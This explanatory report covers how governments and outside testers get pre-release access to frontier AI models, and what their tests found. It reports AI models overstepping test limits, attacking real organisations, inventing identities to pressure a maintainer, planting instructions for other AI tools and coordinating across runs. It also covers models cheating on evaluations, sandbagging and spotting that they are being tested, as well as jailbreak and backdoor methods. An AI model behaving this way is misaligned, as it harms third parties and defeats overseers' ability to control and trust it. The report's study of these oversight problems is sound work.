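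Insurance Journal called the British agreement "similar" to the American one. NIST mentioned evaluations before release, while Microsoft wrote more generally of "collaborative work to test Microsoft's frontier models" with both institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's short announcement, *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety*, does not mention access to unreleased models either. The British institute may have such access, but the announcements do not establish that it does.

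The Australian Government (2026) released its memorandum with Anthropic in April 2026, and it resembles the published British ones. The safety section proposes technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and possible research with universities. Other sections cover energy, data centres, start-ups, training and the use of AI in the public service. Anthropic agrees to follow the government's expectations for data centres, which is more specific than any commitment it makes on testing.

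The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), from late May, describes an agreement for the Australian institute to cooperate with UK AISI, and notes that Australia was still establishing the institute. The two governments aim to share information about AI risks and good ways to test systems. The new institute could learn a lot from this, but the memorandum with Anthropic does not give it its own access to models.

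### What "not legally binding" means

If a company signs a non-binding memorandum and later refuses to provide a model, the government cannot use the memorandum to have a court compel the company to provide it or pay compensation. The three British texts and the Australian one are explicit about their legal status. Outsiders have to rely on descriptions of the US agreements. Jackson reported that the 2024 memoranda were not binding, but NIST's May 2026 announcement does not address legal status.

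The British memoranda often use "will", as in Google DeepMind's promise to deepen its work with UK AISI. This makes a promise clearer than "may" would, but the statement at the end of the memorandum still prevents the government from enforcing it. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, criticises a voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026 for relying on "believe" and "should". The article is by a former negotiator for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can impose conditions on foreign investments. According to the article, government lawyers would insist on "will" or "shall", because it is much easier to tell whether a company has broken that kind of promise.

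The government is equally free to change its mind. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* notes that Britain's memorandum with OpenAI did not stop it from making a deal with Anthropic. Governments can also interfere with each other's arrangements. In 2026, the Trump administration asked American developers not to share unreleased models with UK AISI, and nothing in the published memoranda would have prevented them from complying. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the administration has withdrawn the request.

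A memorandum without legal force can still have practical effects. If a developer gives CAISI written permission to jailbreak its model, the developer would probably struggle to sue the evaluators for jailbreaking it while the permission lasted. The parties can also sign binding agreements alongside a memorandum, for example on confidentiality. The British memoranda expressly leave such agreements unaffected, and the Australian one allows for separate arrangements.

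Companies also have their reputations to protect. Ministers and chief executives sign these documents publicly, and a company that broke a clear promise to a government could expect criticism. But this pressure works only if people can see what the company promised and whether it delivered. If a developer gave CAISI a model two days before release, outsiders could not tell whether it had broken its promise, because they do not know how much notice it had agreed to give.

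### Other ways to arrange access

A contract could fill many of these gaps. It could require a developer to provide a particular version of a model 30 days before release, specify who may see the results and set a penalty for failing to deliver. But a developer may refuse to sign a contract that could delay its product.

The US government also uses cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner do research together. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and intellectual property, but not money. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* reports that CAISI has a CRADA with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing on data held by different organisations.

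In its March slides, NIST says CAISI gets access to models through memoranda, and private tests and data on the spread of AI through CRADAs and similar agreements. CAISI's partners under the latter include METR, the research organisation RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and more than 290 members of a research consortium. NIST does not explain why it chose memoranda for the developers. A CRADA would let the parties set out in more detail who owns the results of their research, but would not by itself give the government a right to every new model.

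Only a law could give the government that right without the developer's agreement. With a statutory power of inspection, officials could demand a model, question staff and penalise a company that refused. A power of approval would go further by barring a company from releasing its product until the regulator agreed. Sanger compares AI with medicines and aircraft, where companies may not approve their own drugs or certify their own planes.

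Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI models with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. It can buy any car on sale, but CAISI cannot buy an unreleased model, so a government that wants to test a model before release must either persuade the developer to give access or have the power to compel it.

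### The arguments for and against memoranda

The main argument for a memorandum is speed. The US institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI within a year of Biden's executive order, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. A memorandum is also easier to change. NIST says it drafted its agreements with enough flexibility to respond quickly to advances in AI. Their survival under Trump is some evidence of this, since the new administration could revise them to suit its priorities instead of starting again.

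Cooperation may also give evaluators better access than a narrowly written law would. Developers have provided models without some or all of their safeguards, and a company that feared punishment might offer only what the law required. NIST (2025) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after working with CAISI. Microsoft argues that testing for national security needs government expertise that companies do not have. The need for expertise is a good reason for companies to work with governments, but not a reason to prefer memoranda, because a regulator with legal powers could employ the same experts.

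The main argument against memoranda is that they leave the company free to decide whether to cooperate at every stage. It can decline to sign. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review. A company that signs can hold back a particular model without breaking any enforceable duty, and it can release one before the evaluators have finished. Three developers had reportedly held models back from the British institute by the spring of 2024.

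The government also has no duty to test what it receives. Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI, which the administration had recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had an annual budget of $10 million and no permanent leader. That budget was about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. A developer could keep every promise in its memorandum and still release a model that the government lacked the staff to examine properly.

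Memoranda seem to work best when both sides already want the test to happen, and CAISI's 40 or more evaluations suggest that both sides often do. Memoranda are less useful when a test matters most to the public but is inconvenient for the developer, for instance because a competitor is about to launch a rival model and the evaluators need another two weeks. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme under an executive order of June 2026 that allows up to 30 days for government access, but none of the published memoranda gives evaluators a minimum time.

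## How much of the model do outside testers get, and for how long?

In a 2026 survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each said the longest continuous access they had given any outside tester before a release was between two and three weeks. Testers could use the model with some or all of its safeguards removed, but neither company reported letting anyone fine-tune it or examine its internals. Testers can establish that a model has a dangerous capability under these conditions, but finding none is weaker evidence, because a longer or deeper test might have found one.

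### Model, information and time

Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. A developer can be generous with one and strict with another, so outsiders learn little about a test from the words "early access".

Access to the model ranges from black-box through grey-box to white-box, and even black-box access varies a lot. The most generous black-box access includes checkpoints from several stages of training, a helpful-only version, the option of switching the filters off, and the model's chain of thought. The chain of thought can help explain a failure. If a tester asks a model to find the flaw in a program and it replies that there isn't one, the chain of thought may show whether it searched and found nothing or found the flaw and decided not to mention it. The chain of thought is not always a faithful record of the model's reasoning,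 but it gives the tester more evidence than the reply alone.

The information given to outside testers can include details of the training data, the model's setup in the finished product, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. The setup includes the system prompt, which is the instructions the developer adds to every conversation. A tester who can read the system prompt can check whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it was told not to or because it lacked the knowledge.

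Developers can share each kind of information in more or less detail. OpenAI once confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This kind of confirmation can reassure a tester that there is no serious disagreement, but to check how the developer ran its tests, the tester needs the methods and sample sizes, and ideally the full reports and transcripts.

Testers who get one to three weeks mostly reuse existing tests, because they usually lack the time to design new ones, repeat failed runs, or build scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). Charnock and colleagues think such short tests will often find only obvious problems. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days, or four weeks, for most evaluations.

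More of one part of access can sometimes make up for less of another. A tester who can see the probabilities behind a model's outputs needs fewer runs to get a precise result, which saves time. But a tester with four days will not get through hundreds of pages of documentation, and even a full description of the training data may not reveal a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers.

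### Three access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels called AL1, AL2 and AL3. The table summarises each level, with an example of a test it permits and one it rules out.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | A test it permits | A test it rules out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, chain of thought, checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, main topics in the training data, brief statements about the developer's own tests, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Asking the helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack, to see what the model can do when it does not refuse | Fine-tuning the model on correct answers, to see whether a low score rises |
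| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, and the filters' responses | AL1 plus tool configurations, settings and the methods behind the developer's tests | At least 20 business days | The fine-tuning test above | Reading the model's internal activity for signs that it is failing on purpose |
| AL3 | AL2 plus all internals, fine-tuning by the tester's own methods, and the filters themselves | AL2 plus a detailed breakdown of the training data, full test reports and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days | Reading the model's internal activity, as above | Retraining the model from scratch without certain documents, to see whether a capability disappears |

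Testers often can't tell whether a model with a low score lacks knowledge or is sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. The fine-tuning test can help them find out. Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of questions about laboratory methods. The tester fine-tunes it on 50 correct answers and then asks it different questions. If the score jumps to 80%, the model probably had most of the knowledge already, because 50 examples could hardly have taught it that much. With AL1, the tester could only keep rewording the questions.

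At AL3, the tester could look for sandbagging more directly. As a model processes an input, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. The tester records these while the model is trying to succeed and again while it is following an instruction to fail. The tester then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart, and applies it to activations from the real test. If the probe indicates that the model is failing on purpose, the low score is not good evidence that the model is safe.

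Every test of a model as it stands seems to be possible at AL3, but the example in the table needs the training data and enough computing power to build a second model.

Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the developer's decision to release depends on the evaluation's result. They believe developers could already offer AL2 without much security risk. However, they based the levels on public information, and companies may have private arrangements that go further.

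Their account of AL1 is also inconsistent. They write that AL1 testers have too little time to design new tests or repeat old ones, yet they give AL1 the same minimum of 20 business days as AL2, where they consider that enough time for both. The first two levels therefore differ in access and information rather than in minimum time.

### Why outputs can miss a capability

Much of the case for going beyond black-box access comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on that paper to describe three weaknesses of tests that rely on outputs.

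Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. This matters most when looking for a backdoor. If a model behaves normally except when a prompt contains one particular phrase, a tester could send a million prompts without including it. Charnock and colleagues, who cite Casper's work, add that black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks.

Testers' assumptions also affect which inputs they choose. A model might do badly on a chemist's exam-style questions in English, but much better if someone split the task into steps, gave it a search tool or asked in another language. The low score would reflect the chemist's choices as much as the model's ability.

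Finally, testers who see only outputs can misjudge the cause of a result. For example, a model might refuse every question that names a certain virus because a separate filter blocks the name. A tester who sees only the refusals might conclude that the model recognises dangerous requests. A malicious user could then get an answer by describing the virus without naming it. A tester who could also see the filter's responses would notice that the filter caused the refusals.

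With white-box access, a tester can change a model's activations directly to push it towards complying with a request, rather than searching for a prompt that works. If the model then gives working instructions for an attack, it has that capability, and a skilled user may be able to bring it out through prompting. But the result can also exaggerate the danger, because there may be no prompt that puts the model in that state. A careful tester would report the result as a sign of what the model could do and then look for a prompt with the same effect.

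The evidence for white-box testing comes from models with public weights. Charnock and colleagues report that no outside evaluator has tried it on a closed model. Developers build closed models in broadly similar ways to open ones, so it would probably work on them too, but nobody has measured how much more an outside tester would find with it.

### What companies report

The best comparison of current practice is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For the summer edition, published in July 2026, it graded nine companies and sent them a questionnaire that included six questions about external testing before release. The questions were mostly multiple choice, with space for comments. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese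 company Z.ai returned the questionnaire.

The table gives the answers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, whose leading models in the index were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark. These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can check very little of them.

| Question | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Longest continuous access for any tester | Two to three weeks | Two to three weeks | No answer |
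| Deepest access for any tester | A helpful-only or base model, without filters | The model with its filters off | A helpful-only or base model, without filters |
| Chain of thought | Available to testers who need it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Limits on queries | Higher than customers' limits, but still capped | Higher than customers' limits, but still capped; set for each tester | Higher than customers' limits, but still capped |
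| Storage of testers' inputs and outputs | None on request, if technically feasible | None, unless the tester agrees to share them | No answer |

OpenAI and Meta reported removing more of the safeguards than Google DeepMind did. Even with its filters off, a model may decline a question that a helpful-only model would answer. Google DeepMind also said it removed the filters relevant to each tester's subject, so a cybersecurity tester may not have been able to see how the model would respond to a biology question.

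The questionnaire also offered two deeper options, fine-tuning without safety restrictions and direct access to the model's activations or weights. None of the three companies chose either, so by their own accounts their testers had black-box access. Even the longest test at OpenAI and Google DeepMind lasted three weeks, or 15 business days, which is less than the 20 in AL1.

These answers describe the best treatment any tester received. If one organisation had two and a half weeks and five others had two days, the company would still have chosen "more than two weeks". Testers of the same model can also receive very different information. OpenAI showed UK AISI its safeguard prototypes, its policy on biological content, the design of its monitoring system, and the monitoring models' chains of thought. It did not report showing all of this to its other testers.

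Anthropic's published answers omit the questions on the depth and length of access. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 says that UK AISI tested checkpoints before release and could read the full chain of thought when it looked for misaligned behaviour. The card does not say how long UK AISI had access.

The institute's printed questionnaire has some errors that call for caution. It still lists GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the companies' leading models, although Google DeepMind labelled its answers as being about Gemini 3.1 Pro. A paragraph about Gemini appears in OpenAI's column. OpenAI's comments refer to GPT-5.5, but some of its multiple-choice answers might describe an earlier model. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the index does not cover models released after that.

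The previous edition, from winter 2025, allows a rough comparison. The Future of Life Institute recorded the same two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, but three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The longest access Google DeepMind gave was therefore shorter for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This may not reflect a change of policy, because the company regards Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update and Gemini 3 Pro as its last new flagship. The earlier edition has no information on external testing of Meta's Llama 4, so Meta's answers in 2026 were more open, whether or not its testing improved.

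xAI reported the longest access in either edition, more than five weeks for Grok-4. That conflicts with Charnock and colleagues, who wrote in January 2026 that no developer appeared to have given testers more than 20 business days. xAI did not name its testers, so outsiders cannot easily establish who is right. It also did not return the 2026 questionnaire.

Outside testers may get a week or less with a model, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write in one place that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with it, and in another that outside evaluators had one week. The winter index dates UK AISI's access to an early version from 22 September 2025, and Anthropic released the model on 29 September. In that time the testers had to run their tests, read the transcripts and report to Anthropic. Apollo worried that the model's low rates of deception might not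 be genuine, because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. A week leaves little time to build new tests to find out.

### How many runs a test needs

Limits on time and queries matter most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model secretly disables its own monitoring in one of every 1,000 runs. If a company's customers start a million runs a day, this would happen about 1,000 times a day, but a tester allowed far fewer runs might never see it.

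If the behaviour occurs with probability p in each run, the chance that it does not occur in one run is 1 − p. The chance that it does not occur in any of n independent runs is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour has a 0.001 probability of appearing in each run, a tester with 500 runs has about a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). With 3,000 runs, that chance falls to about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

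Now suppose that the tester doesn't know the true rate. Each run is a long task in which the model works as an agent and uses two million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The developer caps the tester at 100 million tokens, which is enough for 50 runs. (For comparison, when UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on simulated computer networks, the limits were 50 million and 100 million tokens, presumably for each attempt.) None of the 50 runs shows the behaviour. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets the chance of seeing nothing to 5% and solves for p:

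(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If testers see no cases of a behaviour in 50 runs, its true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, or roughly one run in 17. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing it at least once in 50 runs would be more than 95%. For n runs, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 6% here. A product that showed the behaviour in one run in 17 would be unusable for most serious work, so finding no cases in 50 runs offers limited reassurance.

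A time limit can have the same effect as a token cap. If each run takes two hours and the tester can do ten at once, 3,000 runs take 600 hours, or 25 days without a break. In one week, the tester could complete at most 840 runs, and would have a 43% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000.

Grey-box access can help with short answers. Suppose a model gives a worrying "yes" to a certain question once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who sees only outputs has to ask about 3,000 times to be fairly sure of seeing it. A tester who can read the probability of each possible next word can see the 0.001 probability after asking once. This works much less well for long tasks, because a model could disable its monitoring in countless ways over thousands of steps, and the tester cannot add up the probabilities of them all.

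The calculation also assumes, generously, that the runs are independent and involve the same model, that the tester recognises the behaviour when it occurs, and that the test resembles real use. If a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested, even 100,000 clean runs could make the behaviour seem rarer than it is in real use.

### Obstacles during a test

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both said that a tester's query allowance could depend on what was technically feasible. OpenAI also said that it could not always offer zero data retention, which means storing none of a tester's data, before releasing a new model or product. Without it, a tester with secret questions may have to either share them with the developer or leave them out.

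The model can also change during a test. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5.5 as well as the final launch candidates. In the example above, a tester who splits 3,000 runs evenly between a checkpoint and the launch candidate has only 1,500 runs on the launch candidate, which leaves a 22% chance of missing a one-in-1,000 behaviour.

The model may change further before release. Google DeepMind said it had made very minor fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after its own last round of safety evaluations, while Anthropic and Meta said they had released the same version they evaluated. Changes to the surrounding software or to how people use the model can also make a finding obsolete, even without a new version of the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to write down the assumptions behind each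 finding and to withdraw the finding automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. For instance, a tester could state that a result applied only to a named checkpoint without web access.

Testers may also lack the staff to use extra weeks of access. OpenAI gave METR early access to GPT-5.5, but METR did not evaluate the model directly. OpenAI attributed this to METR's limited capacity and to its work on a longer joint project about AI research and loss of control.

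### Why developers limit access

Developers also restrict access for security reasons. Hurel and colleagues examined these reasons for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence and security think tank. They held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including some from AI companies and testing organisations. Google supported the project. Their report covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators, and they acknowledge that some of the threats they discuss are hypothetical.

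Hurel and colleagues rated how much each kind of access would contribute to each threat. They gave "high" ratings where an attack would be much harder without the access:

- Sending inputs and reading outputs carries a high risk only for bypassing the safeguards. The risk of theft is medium, because someone could train a copy on the model's answers.
- Reading the model's internals carries a high risk of theft and of accidental leaks, since the weights themselves could get out.
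- Changing the internals carries a high risk of tampering. An attacker could remove the safeguards or insert a backdoor that would affect everyone who later used that version.

These ratings do not measure how likely a tester is to do any of this. They can also make ordinary testing sound more dangerous than it is, since every customer can send inputs and read outputs, and looking for ways round the safeguards is part of a tester's job. Early access also gives testers a model without its usual protections and, by the end of the test, a list of its weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues point out that a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack. A hacker could also steal the list of weaknesses, even if the tester is honest.

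In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Testers who use an API could not leak a model this way because they never receive a copy. Most of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe did not involve safety testers. In one, a contractor for Anthropic left a folder of training guidance open to the public. In another, American prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing trade secrets. These incidents show that outsiders and staff can expose valuable information, but they provide little evidence of how often evaluators do.

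Grey-box access gives testers probabilities that make a test more precise, but Charnock and colleagues note that these can also reveal some of a model's internal dimensions and so help a competitor. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another.

Staff time also limits outside testing, because someone at the company has to set up accounts, answer questions, fix problems and supervise anyone with sensitive access. The people who know how to do this securely are likely to be busy just before a launch, and a longer test would take more of their time or delay the release.

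Security is a good reason for developers to be careful with weights and activations, but a weaker reason to end a black-box test after one week. Hurel and colleagues warn that someone with prolonged access could slowly gather enough answers to copy a model, but a query cap would limit that risk in a longer test too. Launch dates and staff time probably explain short tests better.

### Proposed safeguards

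Most of the proposed safeguards come from ordinary computer security. Hurel and colleagues want developers to prevent theft by keeping the weights in secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer where a program can use data without revealing it. A tester could then run an approved analysis of the model's internals and receive only the results. Charnock and colleagues suggest on-site testing as another option, with document rooms and escorts like those in other industries. Enclaves are not yet practical for every test, because they can be slow on very large computations and require all the parties to be online at once.

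Developers would also check testers' backgrounds and security, require a second form of identification at login, and make accounts expire automatically when the test ends. Contracts would require testers to report breaches and destroy data afterwards. Testers who discovered a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. In return, researchers acting in good faith would get protection from liability.

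To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards for evaluations, so that developers and testers don't have to renegotiate every term each time. They also suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate with testers. A small company or academic group might struggle to meet all these requirements. If developers insisted on expensive security for every kind of test, they could end up working only with a few large evaluators. Matching the precautions to the level of access would partly avoid this, since a researcher who only sends questions to an API doesn't need the same security as one who examines weights.

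Hurel and colleagues propose that developers log testers' sessions and review their queries for signs of copying, but this conflicts with zero data retention, which testers request to keep their queries private. A developer could record only the number and timing of queries, which would reveal someone trying to copy the model with millions of questions, but not someone asking a helpful-only model three questions about a weapon. Alternatively, the tester could keep the full log and hand it over only after a suspected breach, but the developer would have to trust the tester to keep it honestly.

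## What have tests under these arrangements found?

By the end of 2025, UK AISI had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, and CAISI had found security flaws in an OpenAI product. In 2026, UK AISI tested models that could break into simulated company networks without human help, and some of these models also attacked targets outside the test. The developers say they fixed some of the weaknesses. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a finding ever changed a release, because testers and developers have published only some of the results.

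### The joint tests of late 2024

The US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and its British counterpart jointly tested two models before their release in late 2024: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 October) and OpenAI's o1 (5 December). The institutes summarised their results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They had access to each model for "a limited period", whose length they did not give. They shared their findings with the developers before each launch and published them four weeks after Sonnet's launch and 13 days after o1's.

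The testers asked the models questions, gave them tasks that required software tools, and had scientists watch the models work. They compared the upgraded Sonnet with three older models (its previous version and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview), and compared o1 with those three and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
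| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity challenges | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% is the most that people have achieved) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither Sonnet nor o1 was far ahead of the older models. In the American cybersecurity test, Sonnet solved 13 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. In the same test, o1 solved 18, including three on cryptography that no other model had solved, but it did worse than an older model on the British challenges.

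The comparison models' scores also changed between the two tests. On the apprentice-level challenges, no model scored above 36% in the Sonnet test. A month later, one of the same four models scored 46%. The comparison models' best score for general reasoning rose from 47% to 58%. UK AISI had probably changed how it ran or scored these tests, so a ten-point difference between two models may be weak evidence that one is more capable.

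The version of OpenAI's model that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

Only the American institute published its results on biology. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, Sonnet did about as well as the comparison models but usually much worse than human experts. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes passed the experts'. Software also helped o1, especially with DNA and protein sequences. Testing either model without software would therefore have underestimated what a scientist could do with it.

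The clearest weakness was in Sonnet's safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most worked. The British testers added some of their own and routinely got round the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other models had the same weakness and that a developer might have further protections against misuse. Neither institute reported testing o1's safeguards.

Neither summary mentions a change that Anthropic or OpenAI made because of the results. The institutes were more open about their methods. Their longer technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) includes the instructions they gave to the model that graded Sonnet's answers to harmful requests.

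### Product security and safeguards in 2025

In 2025, the institutes did more work on finding weaknesses that developers could fix. CAISI, for example, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for a user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the CAISI team used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. In July, the team found two vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer systems an agent was using and impersonate its user on other websites.

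CAISI first thought these vulnerabilities were useless to an attacker. After more analysis, it built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had stopped at its first conclusion, it would have reported the product as safer than it was.

OpenAI said its work with the two institutes had improved security, helped by "rapid feedback loops" for resolving vulnerabilities. In this case, any fix probably reached customers after the launch. Early access was still useful, because CAISI already understood the product when it began its attack.

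OpenAI also worked with UK AISI to find weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and said this work strengthened the safeguards.

Anthropic says it let both institutes attack several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect and block attempts to jailbreak its models, before it deployed models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It says their findings helped it strengthen its protections. This is some of the best evidence that outside testing changed a product before release, because the institutes could attack one version and then see whether the next resisted them. But the evidence comes from the company, and without the attacks' success rate against each version, outsiders cannot judge how much the filters improved.

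That December, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology published *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which summarises two years of UK AISI's tests. The institute measured how long its red teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets round a model's safety rules in general. The time rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, an improvement of roughly 40 times. Every system it tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and protection varied between companies.

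In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that could find universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. If a program can do the searching, a system is less protected by the fact that human experts need longer to find a jailbreak.

### Simulated break-ins, April and May 2026

UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small and weakly defended company network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint succeeded in six of ten.

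OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack, in two of ten attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. UK AISI also gave it shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

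These results show that the attack had become possible, but they are much weaker evidence about which model was better at it. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six successes with about 26% to 88%. The newer checkpoint may therefore have been twice as good as the older one or no better.

UK AISI also found that models kept getting further into the network as they used more tokens. It let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million per attempt but had capped the much older GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 10 million, so part of the gap between old and new models on this range could come from the larger budget.

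UK AISI also estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts take. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted. The institute could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

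In July, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that cheats may score highly without having the skill the test is meant to measure, so testers need to check how it reached its answers as well as count its successes.

### The incident of July 2026

Later that month, UK AISI discovered that some models had attacked real people and organisations during one of its tests. The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, and given the models live internet access so they could download tools.

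In AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. The table breaks them down by model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to other people, and tried to plant instructions where other companies' AI tools might follow them. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases the agent had come close to succeeding and the outcome had depended on people being careful.

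Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of 43 runs, or about a fifth, but that rate is misleading because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. UK AISI described most of the 19 actions as part of a single sustained effort.

The institute's own mistakes contributed to the incident. In some runs, it set up the task wrongly, so the task looked impossible to the agent unless it went beyond the intended limits. But some agents broke the limits even though they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks agents could attack and named several off-limits systems, but it did not explain how agents could use the internet.

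UK AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It then began adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It also started searching its past tests for similar behaviour.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed similar incidents in the previous month, in which their models had hacked real organisations during standard safety tests. Anthropic traced its four incidents to a misconfiguration that had connected the tests to the open internet, although Claude had been told otherwise. It said it would also examine the transcripts from UK AISI's test. In October, UK AISI published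 a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack.

The incident clearly changed how UK AISI runs its tests, but its effect on the developers is less certain. In August, OpenAI paused the parts of its internal work on GPT-6 Astra, its next model, that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring the model for risky actions during training and testing, and promised to advise outside testers on security. OpenAI had good reasons to take these steps after its own incidents, so UK AISI's finding may have made little difference.

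### Unrequested attacks by GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI next tested whether a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would behave the same way. It ran the test before the model's release, with the cyber classifiers off, but this time it simulated the internet so that the model could not reach anyone real. It published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI published the model's system card.

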